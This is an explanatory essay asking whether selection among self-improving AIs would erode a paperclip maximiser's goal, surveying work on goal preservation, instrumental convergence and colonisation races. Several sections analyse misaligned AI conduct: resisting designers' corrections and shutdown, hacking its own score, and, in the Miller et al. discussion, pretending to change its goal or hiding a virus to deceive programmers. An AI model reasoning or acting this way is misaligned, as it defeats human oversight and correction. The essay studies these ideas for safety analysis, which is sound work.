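# Would selection pressure make a self-improving AI give up a narrow goal and care for its successors instead?

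## What does the argument say?

In the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips becomes far more capable than any human, then turns everything within reach into paperclips and the means of making them. It does this to people too, without malice, because they are made of material it can use. The usual explanation for how it becomes so capable is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and these then improve the next ones. The process is a runaway loop if it speeds itself up until the AI far exceeds human ability.

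One objection to this story is that a self-improving machine has to keep producing new versions, and some of them will put more effort into their own successors than into paperclips. Those versions will leave more successors, so over time they will crowd out the paperclip makers. According to the objection, the goal then fades and the self-improvement loop fails with it.

The objection treats two claims as one. The displacement claim is that selection replaces the narrow goal with other traits, such as care for successors. The blocking claim is that the conflict between the goal and successors prevents a runaway loop. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

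### Goals, sub-goals and the intelligence explosion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the paperclip example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first used it to show that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have an arbitrary goal. Its only goal might be to make paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later used the example to illustrate an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

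Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, gives a stricter definition. The machine takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and it scores an outcome in proportion to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. It would therefore spend a century building factories and making no paperclips if it expected that to lead to a larger total in the end. A note below the entry adds that people often use the phrase loosely for any AI whose goal is far enough from human preferences to leave a worthless world behind. An objection that worked only for paperclips would therefore do little to answer the argument.

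Philosophers distinguish an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, or sub-goals, which it wants only because they help it reach a final goal. For the machine in the story, paperclips are the final goal, and steel, energy and computing power are instrumental. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) builds two theses on this distinction. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few sub-goals, such as staying in existence and becoming more intelligent, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will pursue them whatever else they want. Bostrom's human example is filling out a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do but most people with plans of any kind have a reason to do.

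The same paper has a remark about offspring that matters a good deal for the objection. An alien that had evolved would plausibly care about protecting its young, Bostrom noted, but an artificial mind need not care about that intrinsically, even to the slightest degree. A paperclip maximiser that builds successors therefore starts out valuing them as it values steel. The displacement claim is that selection can turn this means into an end, or at least into what the surviving machines spend their time on. (Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on AI drives, argued that a machine of this sort would also protect its goal against change, which is the most obvious reply.)

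The mathematician I. J. Good described the self-improvement loop before the paperclip example existed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom named two routes for it, better hardware and the machine's improvements to its own source code. He also pointed out that once an artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it, so such minds could soon exist in great numbers. But he allowed that efficiency might favour putting all the hardware into a single intellect. The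 objection requires a future with many such minds, or something like it, because selection works on populations.

### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of the conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). A population will evolve as long as its individuals differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those respects.

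The listed conditions don't include having genes or being alive. Lewontin stressed that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and that they need not compete for anything scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat will still change in proportion if one divides faster. He also reported test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on bare molecules of RNA. With a chemical in the mixture that hinders copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, and it had that advantage without wanting anything.

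In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) revised the standard requirements for natural selection, and several of his changes matter for machines. Offspring need not inherit reproductive success itself, only the trait behind it. The resemblance can be loose, as long as parent and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Variation need not be random, and he gives no theoretical weight to the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Machines would therefore not fall outside Darwin's scheme by definition just because AIs designed their successors on purpose, which answers one quick reply to the objection. Deliberate design can still weaken selection, by making the copies exact or by correcting the deviant ones.

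Godfrey-Smith also showed that counting each individual's offspring can fail to show which type will become more common. Suppose that every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. The A population then doubles every day, while the B population grows by a factor of about 1.41. Starting with one of each, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days. A machine that stops to make paperclips between one successor and the next is like type B. It may build as many successors as its rival and still become rare.

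### The argument in five steps

With these pieces in place, the objection goes as follows.

1. An AI improves by making successors, which may be separate systems, changed copies or its own rewritten self.
2. Successors vary in how they divide their effort between making paperclips and building and protecting further successors.
3. Versions that build and protect more successors leave more of them, and these tend to divide their effort in the same way.
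4. After enough rounds, machines that put successors first make up nearly the whole population, and paperclip making survives only as a remnant.
5. So the narrow goal cannot drive a runaway loop.

Steps one to four together imply the displacement claim. They are Lewontin's conditions applied to machines, and the trait under selection is the share of effort that goes to successors. Each step can fail. If an AI rewrites itself and keeps only the new version, there is only one machine at a time, so there is no population in which a trait could spread. If every successor divides its effort exactly as its maker did, step two is false. If successors divide their effort at random, regardless of how their makers did, step three is false. If all four steps hold, the population drifts away from making paperclips even if no machine decides to abandon them.

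The blocking claim enters only at step five. No published argument discussed below takes that step, and two of them point the other way.

### Berglas and the pencil on its point

The bluntest published version of steps one to four is Anthony Berglas's post on the forum LessWrong, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. He starts from the claim that a paperclip AI makes paperclips because the people who built it would otherwise turn it off, much as an apple tree makes juicy apples because people look after trees that do. That reason disappears once people lose control of the AI.

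Berglas then imagines several superintelligences that make paperclips. Through some random event or programming error, one of them loses that goal. It no longer spends resources on useless paperclips, so over time it becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them all. Eventually it breaks up into competing AIs. Berglas compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilled person can keep the pencil up for a long time, but sooner or later a puff of wind knocks it over, and it never rights itself.

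Much of the argument depends on the image of the pencil, which makes the loss of the goal irreversible. The image also assumes that nothing is acting to prevent that loss. One commenter on the post replied that the original AI would use resources to guard its values and would destroy AIs with competing goals while they were young, since that leads to more paperclips in the long run. Another agreed with Berglas and described the disadvantage more precisely than he had, arguing that a paperclip maximiser must split its exponential growth between becoming more powerful and making paperclips, while a rival that only seeks power does not have to.

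Berglas went beyond displacement and held that every agent has one ultimate goal, to exist, and that all its other goals serve this one. This seems to stretch the word "goal" too far. He applies it to genes, and a commenter objected that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had no goal to exist in any ordinary sense. A similar later forum post, *There is only one goal or drive*, concedes that its central premise, that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, is a tautology. We can learn little about what any machine wants from a tautology about which machines remain. Steps one to four need only a difference in behaviour that successors inherit, not this larger thesis.

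A second mismatch is that the objection has machines coming to care for their successors, which Berglas did not expect. Software does not die of old age, so on his account an AI has no need for children as separate beings and would never know parental love. He expected selection to leave machines that are good at existing and at gathering hardware. "Putting successors first" is thus best read as a description of where the machines' effort goes. The further claim that they feel affection would need its own evidence.

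### Arun and the question of who enforces the goal

In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suspects that a world devoted to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich, with interplanetary missions, vast scientific projects and perhaps even play and art, though possibly without humans. The machines might all run identical software and cooperate almost perfectly. Or the system might deliberately keep different software running so that rival approaches can compete, which would introduce variation and selection.

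Arun argues that what happens next depends on whether a central authority continues to enforce paperclip production. Without one, a machine might put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips. Another might save material by making its paperclips smaller, which still follows the letter of its goal. The machines that reproduce more effectively come to dominate, and paperclip making becomes a vestigial habit that no longer serves them. Arun's argument requires only small differences in emphasis, which are much more likely to arise than the accident in Berglas's argument, which deletes the goal outright.

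In Arun's account, a central controller would make the civilisation more like a single organism, whose parts work together as selflessly as the cells of a body. Enforcement would limit the drift but not end it, because copying errors would still happen and some parts would go rogue, as cells turn cancerous. The controller would eliminate many of these parts but perhaps not all, especially where culling them would use more resources than tolerating them. A small ecosystem of rogue machines might persist inside or around the larger system.

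Bostrom calls an agent a singleton if it has no significant rival and can settle policy for everyone. Berglas conceded that natural selection would no longer apply to a single AI without competition, but he doubted that this would last, because any part of the AI that began to improve itself would come to dominate the rest. That is possible, but it is an assertion about the inner workings of a machine nobody has built. Arun's comparison with the body suggests a more mixed outcome, since most bodies keep most of their cells under control for decades. Whether many AIs would compete in the first place is a separate dispute. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, examine the best-known argument that they would, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks.

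### The missing premise

If displacement happens as Berglas and Arun describe, the machines that remain put their effort into successors. Nothing so far implies that they stop making those successors more capable. A firm that began by selling books can give up books and keep growing. If more capable successors are better at surviving and multiplying, the same selection that removed the paperclip goal will speed up the improvement.

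Berglas concluded that the AIs that end up existing would be ones that recursively self-improve. An AI that improved itself would soon be more intelligent than one that did not, and would displace it. He considered the objection that self-improvement is a kind of suicide, since the old version stops running when the new one takes over, so natural selection might be expected to weed it out. He answered that some animals, such as the giant Pacific octopus, die soon after producing offspring, and their species still do well.

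The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further, arguing that a machine devoted to paperclips has to keep translating that everyday concept into its changing picture of physics and resist changes that would make it more adaptable. Both take effort. Competitors that pursue intelligence directly avoid this work, so the essay predicts that the pursuit of greater intelligence will displace the narrow goal. This agrees with the displacement claim but reverses the blocking claim, because the loop continues and the goal is lost.

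Step five therefore has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, something other than paperclips will drive the loop after enough rounds. That follows from step four, but it gives no reason to expect the loop to stop. On the strong reading, there is no runaway loop at all, which requires a further premise. One candidate is that selection rewards numbers more than intelligence. A commenter on the 2026 essay suggested this, citing the success of ants and arguing that where copying takes few resources, swarms of simple, quickly mutating programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of anything, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the more intelligent side already exists when the contest begins.

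The strong reading also has a problem with timing. Step four applies only "after enough rounds", and one reader of Berglas's post remarked that natural selection needs iterations before it has any effect. Bostrom thought that an AI might go from roughly human-level to superintelligent in days. If that takes only a handful of rounds, a paperclip maximiser could become superintelligent first and lose its goal later, too late to help anyone it had already harmed.

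The other candidate premise is that an AI might decline to build successors if it foresaw the drift. The economist Joshua Gans and the legal scholar Peter Salib have each defended a version of this idea. It would support the blocking claim without steps two to four, because an AI that forgoes improvement to keep its goal never creates the population in which that goal could lose out.

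## Would a paperclip maker choose to keep its goal?

The displacement claim is about populations, but before any population exists there is one machine deciding what to build next. If that machine can choose its successors' goals and wants them all to make paperclips, the variant that would take over may never appear. The standard answer is that a paperclip maker with no rivals, free to design its successors as it liked, would keep its goal.

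### Judging a new goal by the old one

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. It is often called goal preservation, an agent's effort to ensure that its later versions keep its present final goal.

Omohundro explains his reasoning most clearly in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). When a machine changes its own software, the effects last for the rest of its existence. A faster algorithm keeps helping, and a small error in the goal keeps doing harm, as measured by the machine's earlier goal. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. An agent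 that can foresee such a change will study itself closely before it changes anything. It will also want to state its goal explicitly, because a later version could easily damage a goal buried in complicated code.

Suppose a paperclip maker is considering a change that would make its goal producing staples instead of paperclips. It predicts what it would do after the change and what the world would look like as a result, then scores that world by the number of paperclips, the only measure it has. After the change it would make staples, so the predicted world has few paperclips and the change scores badly. The future machine might be entirely satisfied with its staples, but that satisfaction doesn't add to the score.

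A person can do this calculation without being fond of paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. Those people would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or searching for a better plan.

Bostrom called the same tendency goal-content integrity and restricted it to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its sub-goals as it learns more. He also thought that for software, keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can switch bodies and duplicate itself has little reason to protect any particular copy. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger one can take control. On this view, a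 paperclip maker loses nothing when a successor replaces it if the successor also wants paperclips.

Omohundro said in the talk that competitors and natural selection can only act against weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, while a machine that examines its own design can look for weaknesses in advance and remove them. This bears directly on the displacement claim because a paperclip maker, unlike a lineage of bacteria, could notice that it was drifting.

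### A choice between two successors

Suppose the paperclip maker owns one factory, which in a year can either make a million paperclips or help build more factories, and that everything ends after eleven years. The machine must choose between two designs for its successor. The loyal design's goal is to make paperclips. It would double the number of factories every year for ten years, then spend the last year making paperclips. The prolific design's only goal is to produce further successors. It would triple the number of factories every year and never make a paperclip.

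After ten years the loyal design has 1,024 factories and the prolific one has 59,049. The loyal design then makes about a billion paperclips, and the prolific design makes none. The machine therefore chooses the loyal design, even though the prolific one would have about 58 times as many factories. It would make the same choice if the loyal design had only a one-in-ten chance of still wanting paperclips in the eleventh year and made none otherwise, because the expected total would be about 102 million, compared with zero for the prolific design.

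But the result depends heavily on the prolific design making zero paperclips. If it kept a slight interest in them and gave them more than 1,024/59,049 of its factories, or about 1.7%, in the last year, it would win. If the factories grew for twenty years instead of ten, about 0.03% would be enough. A paperclip maker that judges everything by its present goal may therefore build a successor that spends almost all its effort on further successors, because that would lead to more paperclips. Goal preservation rules out successors that are useless for making paperclips, but it allows ones that seem to an observer to have more or less forgotten about them.

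The example also assumes that the loyal design has to grow more slowly, but wanting paperclips doesn't obviously require that. A loyal machine could follow the prolific machine's building programme for ten years and then switch to making paperclips, which would give it about 59 billion of them. A reply to Berglas's post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* made the general point that if acting like a machine whose values had drifted would lead to more paperclips, a paperclip maximiser would act that way anyway, and its values would not have to drift. The objection therefore works only if keeping the goal itself puts the machine at a disadvantage, either because it spends effort guarding the goal or because it makes paperclips too early.

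How early the machine makes paperclips depends partly on its patience, a point raised in the same discussion. Suppose that factories last indefinitely, that a year of building multiplies their number by *g*, and that the machine values a paperclip made next year *d* times as much as one made now. Another year of building is worthwhile if *g* × *d* is greater than one. If the number of factories triples and *d* is 0.5, the product is 1.5 and the machine keeps building. If *d* is 0.3, the product is 0.9 and the machine starts making paperclips immediately.

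Endless growth is an awkward case for defenders of goal preservation. If growth never slowed and the product stayed above one, the machine would always have a reason to put off the first paperclip for another year. It would keep its goal perfectly but never make a paperclip. In a finite world, matter and energy run short, so growth slows and the machine eventually makes paperclips, though perhaps very late.

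### Can successors stay a mere means?

In a separate exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that a paperclip maker wouldn't get far unless it also built more paperclip makers, so it would have to count its copies as a form of paperclip or it might dismantle itself for the metal. Another replied that the machine only has to know that copies lead to more paperclips, just as people who want chocolate leave cocoa farms standing without believing that growing cocoa is good in itself. When a copy became inefficient, the machine would take it apart and make paperclips from it.

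This seems right. In the example above, the loyal machine stops building in the eleventh year, when a new factory would come too late to make anything. The prolific machine keeps building. Until then the two might behave identically, so an observer can't infer a change of goal from how much effort a machine puts into its successors.

An agent can also put nearly all its effort into something it values only as a means. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using extra resources indefinitely to recheck that they meet the specification, as long as no other action had a higher expected score.

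*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of means in this sense. The model divides a universe into regions, and an agent chooses an action in each one. Some actions use resources and others produce them. The agent adopts whichever plan ends in the state it values most. A "cheap lunch", such as building solar panels, is a plan within one region that may need resources to get started but returns all of them and produces more. The paper proves that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, then every optimal plan includes some resource-producing action in that region.

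Their toy example is a universe of bits, in which the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins the bit but yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. If the regions it cares about have enough zeros to flip, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it is indifferent to.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a successor is a "cheap lunch" if it returns at least the resources used to build it. The agent builds the successor for those resources, without valuing it for its own sake, and has no reason to build it once extra resources have no use. This supports one half of the case against displacement, that successors would remain a means to the agent's goal. The model can't support the other half, that the agent would keep its goal, because the goal is fixed and no available action would change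 it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares restated Omohundro's claim about goal preservation but didn't prove it. They conceded that their framework could represent self-preservation "only crudely", because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on.

Humans sometimes knowingly take on a new final goal. In Bostrom's example, people who choose to become parents may foresee that they will love the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children when they make the choice. He suggested several explanations, including that they already want to be the kind of person who cares about someone in that way. A paperclip maker has no such wish unless somebody put it there, so parenthood, the most natural model for a machine that comes to love its successors, doesn't carry over.

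### What the proof of goal preservation assumes

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) addresses the result that Benson-Tilsen and Soares left unproved. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. In the paper's model, the agent chooses at every step both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. In another version, it chooses its next policy, the rule by which it picks actions. It can make any change it wants. Its choices depend on how it scores the future, and the paper compares three kinds of agent.

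| Agent | Which goal scores the future? | Who does it expect to choose later actions? | What happens to the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present or its future self | It rewrites the goal |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | It is indifferent and may lose the goal by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future self, with any changes | It keeps the goal |

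A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum utility. If the maximum is 1 and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, its total is 1/(1−γ), which no other policy can beat. Everitt and colleagues described a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing it back. In the worst case, the result is what they called a survival agent, which cares only about continuing to exist. Berglas expected selection to produce something similar, but here the cause is a design fault in a single machine, with no competition.

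A realistic chess player would leave the bug alone, because its future self would be content with any move and so would win fewer games. If the present policy is the best one by the original goal, it won't choose a next policy that would do worse in some situation it might actually meet, because that would lower the present policy's score. So the next policy is also the best by the original goal, and the same reasoning applies to the one after it. Everitt and colleagues fairly called the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". Their stronger result is that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, whereas an earlier proof had shown only that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself.

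The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it. It covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, so somebody else could still rewrite the goal. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. The chess player might keep its goal and hack the program that reports the score. Omohundro thought that this depends on how the designers state the goal. A machine that wants a high number in its register of games won can raise the number directly, but doing so wouldn't help a machine that wants to win games.

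A realistic agent may still be bad for people. Everitt and colleagues noted that if the designers specify the goal wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they build it to learn its goal gradually by updating its utility function, it will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. The property that keeps a paperclip maker's goal from drifting would also prevent anyone from persuading it to give up that goal.

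### Changing the goal in order to serve it

Another assumption in the proof is that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. This is reasonable if nobody can look inside the agent. But if other agents can inspect its goal and treat it accordingly, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

Omohundro had already listed three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to itself, or it might delete part of a utility function that takes up too much storage. He found the third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting. An agent could add a desire for revenge to its goal and show this to a potential attacker. If retaliating would set back the agent's other goals, the threat deters nobody unless the agent wants to carry it out.

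*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this idea, arguing that an AI should change its goal if and only if it expects the change to leave it better off by its current goal. This usually requires that other agents' treatment of the AI matters to it, and that they can at least partly observe what it wants. The paper argues that an AI can't always get more paperclips by behaving differently and keeping its goal, because sometimes the better behaviour includes changing the goal, as when a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot you unless your values really change.

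In their opening story, a paperclip maker's nervous programmers might switch it off. A promise to look after them wouldn't be credible, because the machine would have no reason to keep its word once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

Suppose the loyal successor from the earlier example is in the same position. Its programmers will switch it off with 90% probability if it wants only paperclips, but will leave it running if it adopts the mixed goal and so gives them half its factories. It can expect to make about 102 million paperclips if it keeps the pure goal and 512 million if it changes, so its current goal gives it a reason to adopt the mixed one.

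A paperclip maker would gain even more by pretending to change its goal than by changing it, if the lie worked. A successful pretence is worth 1,024 million paperclips. If the programmers always switch off a machine they catch, pretending is the better choice in this example whenever it has more than an even chance of success. Miller and colleagues accepted that an AI would gain most by falsely convincing others that it had changed. It might even change its goal sincerely but hide a virus that changes it back later. Others would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. So a machine would really change its goal only if it were weak enough to need others' goodwill and too transparent to fool them.

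The same logic applies to bargaining and blackmail. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent is just like it. Blackmailers also have little reason to target an AI that visibly hates giving in.

At the moment of such a change, the agent still serves its old goal by construction, but there is no guarantee that it will later. Miller and colleagues illustrate why with a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance. Each adopts a goal that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful third AI, whose goal is to have more thumbtacks and no paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose that war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. Under the mixed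 goal, war scores 100 and giving in scores 150, so both give in. The former paperclip maker had good reasons to agree to each change, but it now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

The paperclip maker could have protected itself by adding a clause to the mixed goal forbidding any later change that would be worse by the original goal. But such a clause may make allies trust it less, and it changed its goal to gain their trust. I don't think this problem has a general solution, and the paper doesn't claim one.

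The argument goes furthest in what Miller and colleagues called a hyper-competitive environment, where many AIs compete for resources they need to survive and being slightly less competitive than a neighbour is fatal. The AIs all have the same technology and can't agree to limit the competition. Let *p* be the share of its goal that an AI devotes to influencing the others, for instance by being a dependable ally. If a higher *p* always brings more resources, every AI has to match its neighbours to survive, and *p* moves towards one. The AIs might then converge on nearly the same utility function. Miller and colleagues stressed that this is only a possibility, since different surroundings might favour different goals, or a mixture of aggressive and passive AIs might be stable.

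This comes closer to the displacement claim than anything a lone machine would do, but unlike in the objection, the AIs survive because they are good at influencing their peers, not because they care for their successors. Miller and colleagues also thought the weight on paperclips would probably never reach zero, because a former paperclip maker would likely have included a protective clause. Even a small weight could mean an enormous number of paperclips if the AI controlled enough of the universe. They thought an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its goal unchanged, and that their analysis did not weaken the case that such an AI is dangerous.

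### Wanting to keep a goal and managing to keep it

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the 2026 essay that expects the pursuit of intelligence to prevail, separates the question of whether a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist at all from the question of whether realistic training, self-modification and competition would leave its goal in place. The proof by Everitt and colleagues concerns an ideal agent that knows exactly what each change to itself will do, so it helps with the second question only as far as real machines resemble that agent.

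Current AIs don't closely resemble a paperclip maker with one clear goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that today's AIs understand the numbers that make up their networks no better than people understand their own neurons. It predicts that this will change and that AIs will then repair whatever they regard as flaws. An AI that starts with a jumble of drives might, on reflection, discard some of them. For example, it might replace something like curiosity with a calculation of what new information is worth. If making paperclips were only one of many drives, the AI might decide to remove it, even without competition from rivals or errors in copying.

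A machine with a single clear goal is in a better position, but it still has to build a successor that shares the goal and check that it does, even though the successor may be more intelligent than its maker. The arguments for goal preservation show that the machine would want to do this, but not how often it would succeed.

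## Do machines that put successors first crowd out paperclip makers?

A paperclip maker may try to give every successor its goal and sometimes fail. Suppose many machines are competing, and a few no longer aim to make paperclips and put everything into building more machines. According to the displacement claim, machines like these will eventually make up nearly the whole population. Whether they do depends mainly on how much growth the others give up to make paperclips and on how many rounds of building there are.

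### A model with two types of machine

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. In each round, every machine builds its successors and then wears out. Type S (for successors) spends nothing on paperclips and leaves 2.0 successors on average. Type P (for paperclips) spends 10% of its resources on paperclips and leaves 1.8. Successors are always the same type as their maker.

The number of S machines per P machine then grows by a factor of 2.0/1.8, or about 1.11, every round. If there is one S for every million Ps at the start, the two types are equally common after ln(1,000,000)/ln(2.0/1.8) rounds, which is about 131. After another 66 rounds, only one machine in a thousand is a P. A cheaper goal lasts much longer:

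| Share of resources P spends on paperclips | Successors per P machine | Rounds until S and P are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | about 131 |
| 1% | 1.98 | about 1,375 |
| One part in a trillion | almost 2.0 | about 14 trillion |

When the Ps' disadvantage per round is small, the number of rounds is roughly 13.8 divided by that disadvantage. The starting numbers matter much less. With one S per billion Ps and a 10% disadvantage, the wait is about 197 rounds instead of 131.

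A short burst of growth would therefore end before selection had much effect. After 40 rounds in the 10% case, a million P machines have become about 16 million billion, but only about 7 in 100,000 machines are S. Paperclip makers that multiplied this fast could do enormous harm while S machines were still rare.

Growth at this rate couldn't last until S caught up anyway. If each machine weighs a kilogram, the population would outweigh the Earth in the 74th round, when S makes up about 0.25% of it. By round 131, the population would weigh more than a billion Suns.

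So displacement requires competition to continue after rapid growth ends, and it might well continue. Bostrom (2004) noted in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a population of digital minds could double within days or less, while even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly. He expected a freely reproducing population to reach the resource limit almost at once. After that, each machine can gain only what another loses or fails to claim.

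Suppose there is room for only a fixed number of machines, and each round's successors fill the places in proportion to the numbers of each type. The ratio of S to P machines still grows by a factor of 1.11 every round, but now the number of P machines falls. If a round takes a year, S machines are in the majority after a little more than a century, which is long for a runaway loop but short for a civilisation that expects to last millions of years.

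But in this version, places become free only when machines wear out. If a P machine can repair itself indefinitely and defend what it holds, S's extra successors have nowhere to go, and P can keep making paperclips on its own territory unless S takes it by force.

Copying errors make S overtake P sooner, especially when P's goal uses few resources. Suppose that one in a million of P's successors turns out to be an S. In the 10% case, the two types are then equally common after about 109 rounds instead of 131. When the goal uses only a trillionth of P's resources, errors alone turn half of P's line into S after about 693,000 rounds, whereas selection alone would have needed trillions. Copying errors could therefore eliminate a goal that uses almost no resources long before selection would. How reliable the copying could be is a separate question.

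### Copying first and making paperclips later

P loses in the model because it makes paperclips in every round. A patient P would put off making them, like the loyal factory builder in the earlier example, and leave 2.0 successors, as S does. Its only remaining disadvantage would be having to preserve the goal.

In 2012, Carl Shulman estimated how small this disadvantage might be. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe from nearby stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at nearly top speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. The same argument applies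 to a machine that wants to make paperclips, since it could also expand first and make them later.

Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes, which must build more probes and fuel wherever they arrive. Each probe would need an AI and a store of astronomical and technical information, perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggested that directives about what to do after the expansion might increase the storage needed by a billionth. The rest of the probe could weigh far more than its storage, so the directives might slow travel by only about a trillionth.

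The Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts over a journey of ten billion light years. At close to the speed of light, they would arrive about four days late. Meteorite impacts and variations in the distance between stars would matter far more. Shulman was guessing about engineering that nobody has done, but even if he was wrong by a factor of a million, the Eudaimonians would be ten thousand light years behind, only a millionth of the distance.

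Shulman also pointed out that the reachable universe is finite. If unclaimed resources went on forever, even a tiny speed penalty would eventually be ruinous, because faster probes would surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, and probes could reach only those within a few billion light years. This limits how far selection could favor the faster probes.

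If probes in the two-type model travel ten light years between rounds of building, they need a billion rounds to cover ten billion light years. If the goal reduces P's successors by a trillionth each round, S goes from one per million Ps to about 1.001 per million over the entire journey.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had studied such colonisation races, largely agreed in a comment. He wrote that a civilisation that starts with a large share of the frontier can end up with a large share of the resources the race doesn't use up. To do this, it must compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a place for its own purposes only once that place is too far behind the frontier to help in the race. "But that does require a lot of foresight and self-control," he added. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

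Hanson's condition about the starting share matters because patience lets P keep its share but not increase it. If S were already in the majority when P learned to wait, P would stay in the minority.

Among machines that plan ahead, then, selection should work against impatience much more than against any particular goal. The human evidence for this is mixed. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson conceded that theories of how investing organisations would behave if selection had favoured a long view don't match real behaviour very well. An alliance that saved patiently at high rates of return could buy future influence cheaply, yet today's alliances save less than this would suggest. Individuals have a reason to save less, because they die and can't easily control whoever spends their money afterwards. Hanson thought these obstacles should matter much less for larger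 cultural units. If large organisations also find it difficult to control future agents, patient machines may face the same difficulty.

### When can a paperclip maker copy its rival?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) named the general form of Shulman's argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The name comes from the mathematics of games, where "stealing" a strategy means adopting the other player's. Christiano had people and their AIs in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a P machine that copies everything S does until the last moment.

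Christiano's assumption is a premise for the sake of argument, not a finding. Another researcher, Wei Dai, objected in the comments that Christiano seemed to be proposing a goal to work towards. Christiano answered that he had meant a premise, and agreed that the research goal of making it true could use a better name. Wei Dai also doubted that people could steal a strategy too complex for them to understand, but a paperclip maker as intelligent as its rivals wouldn't have that problem.

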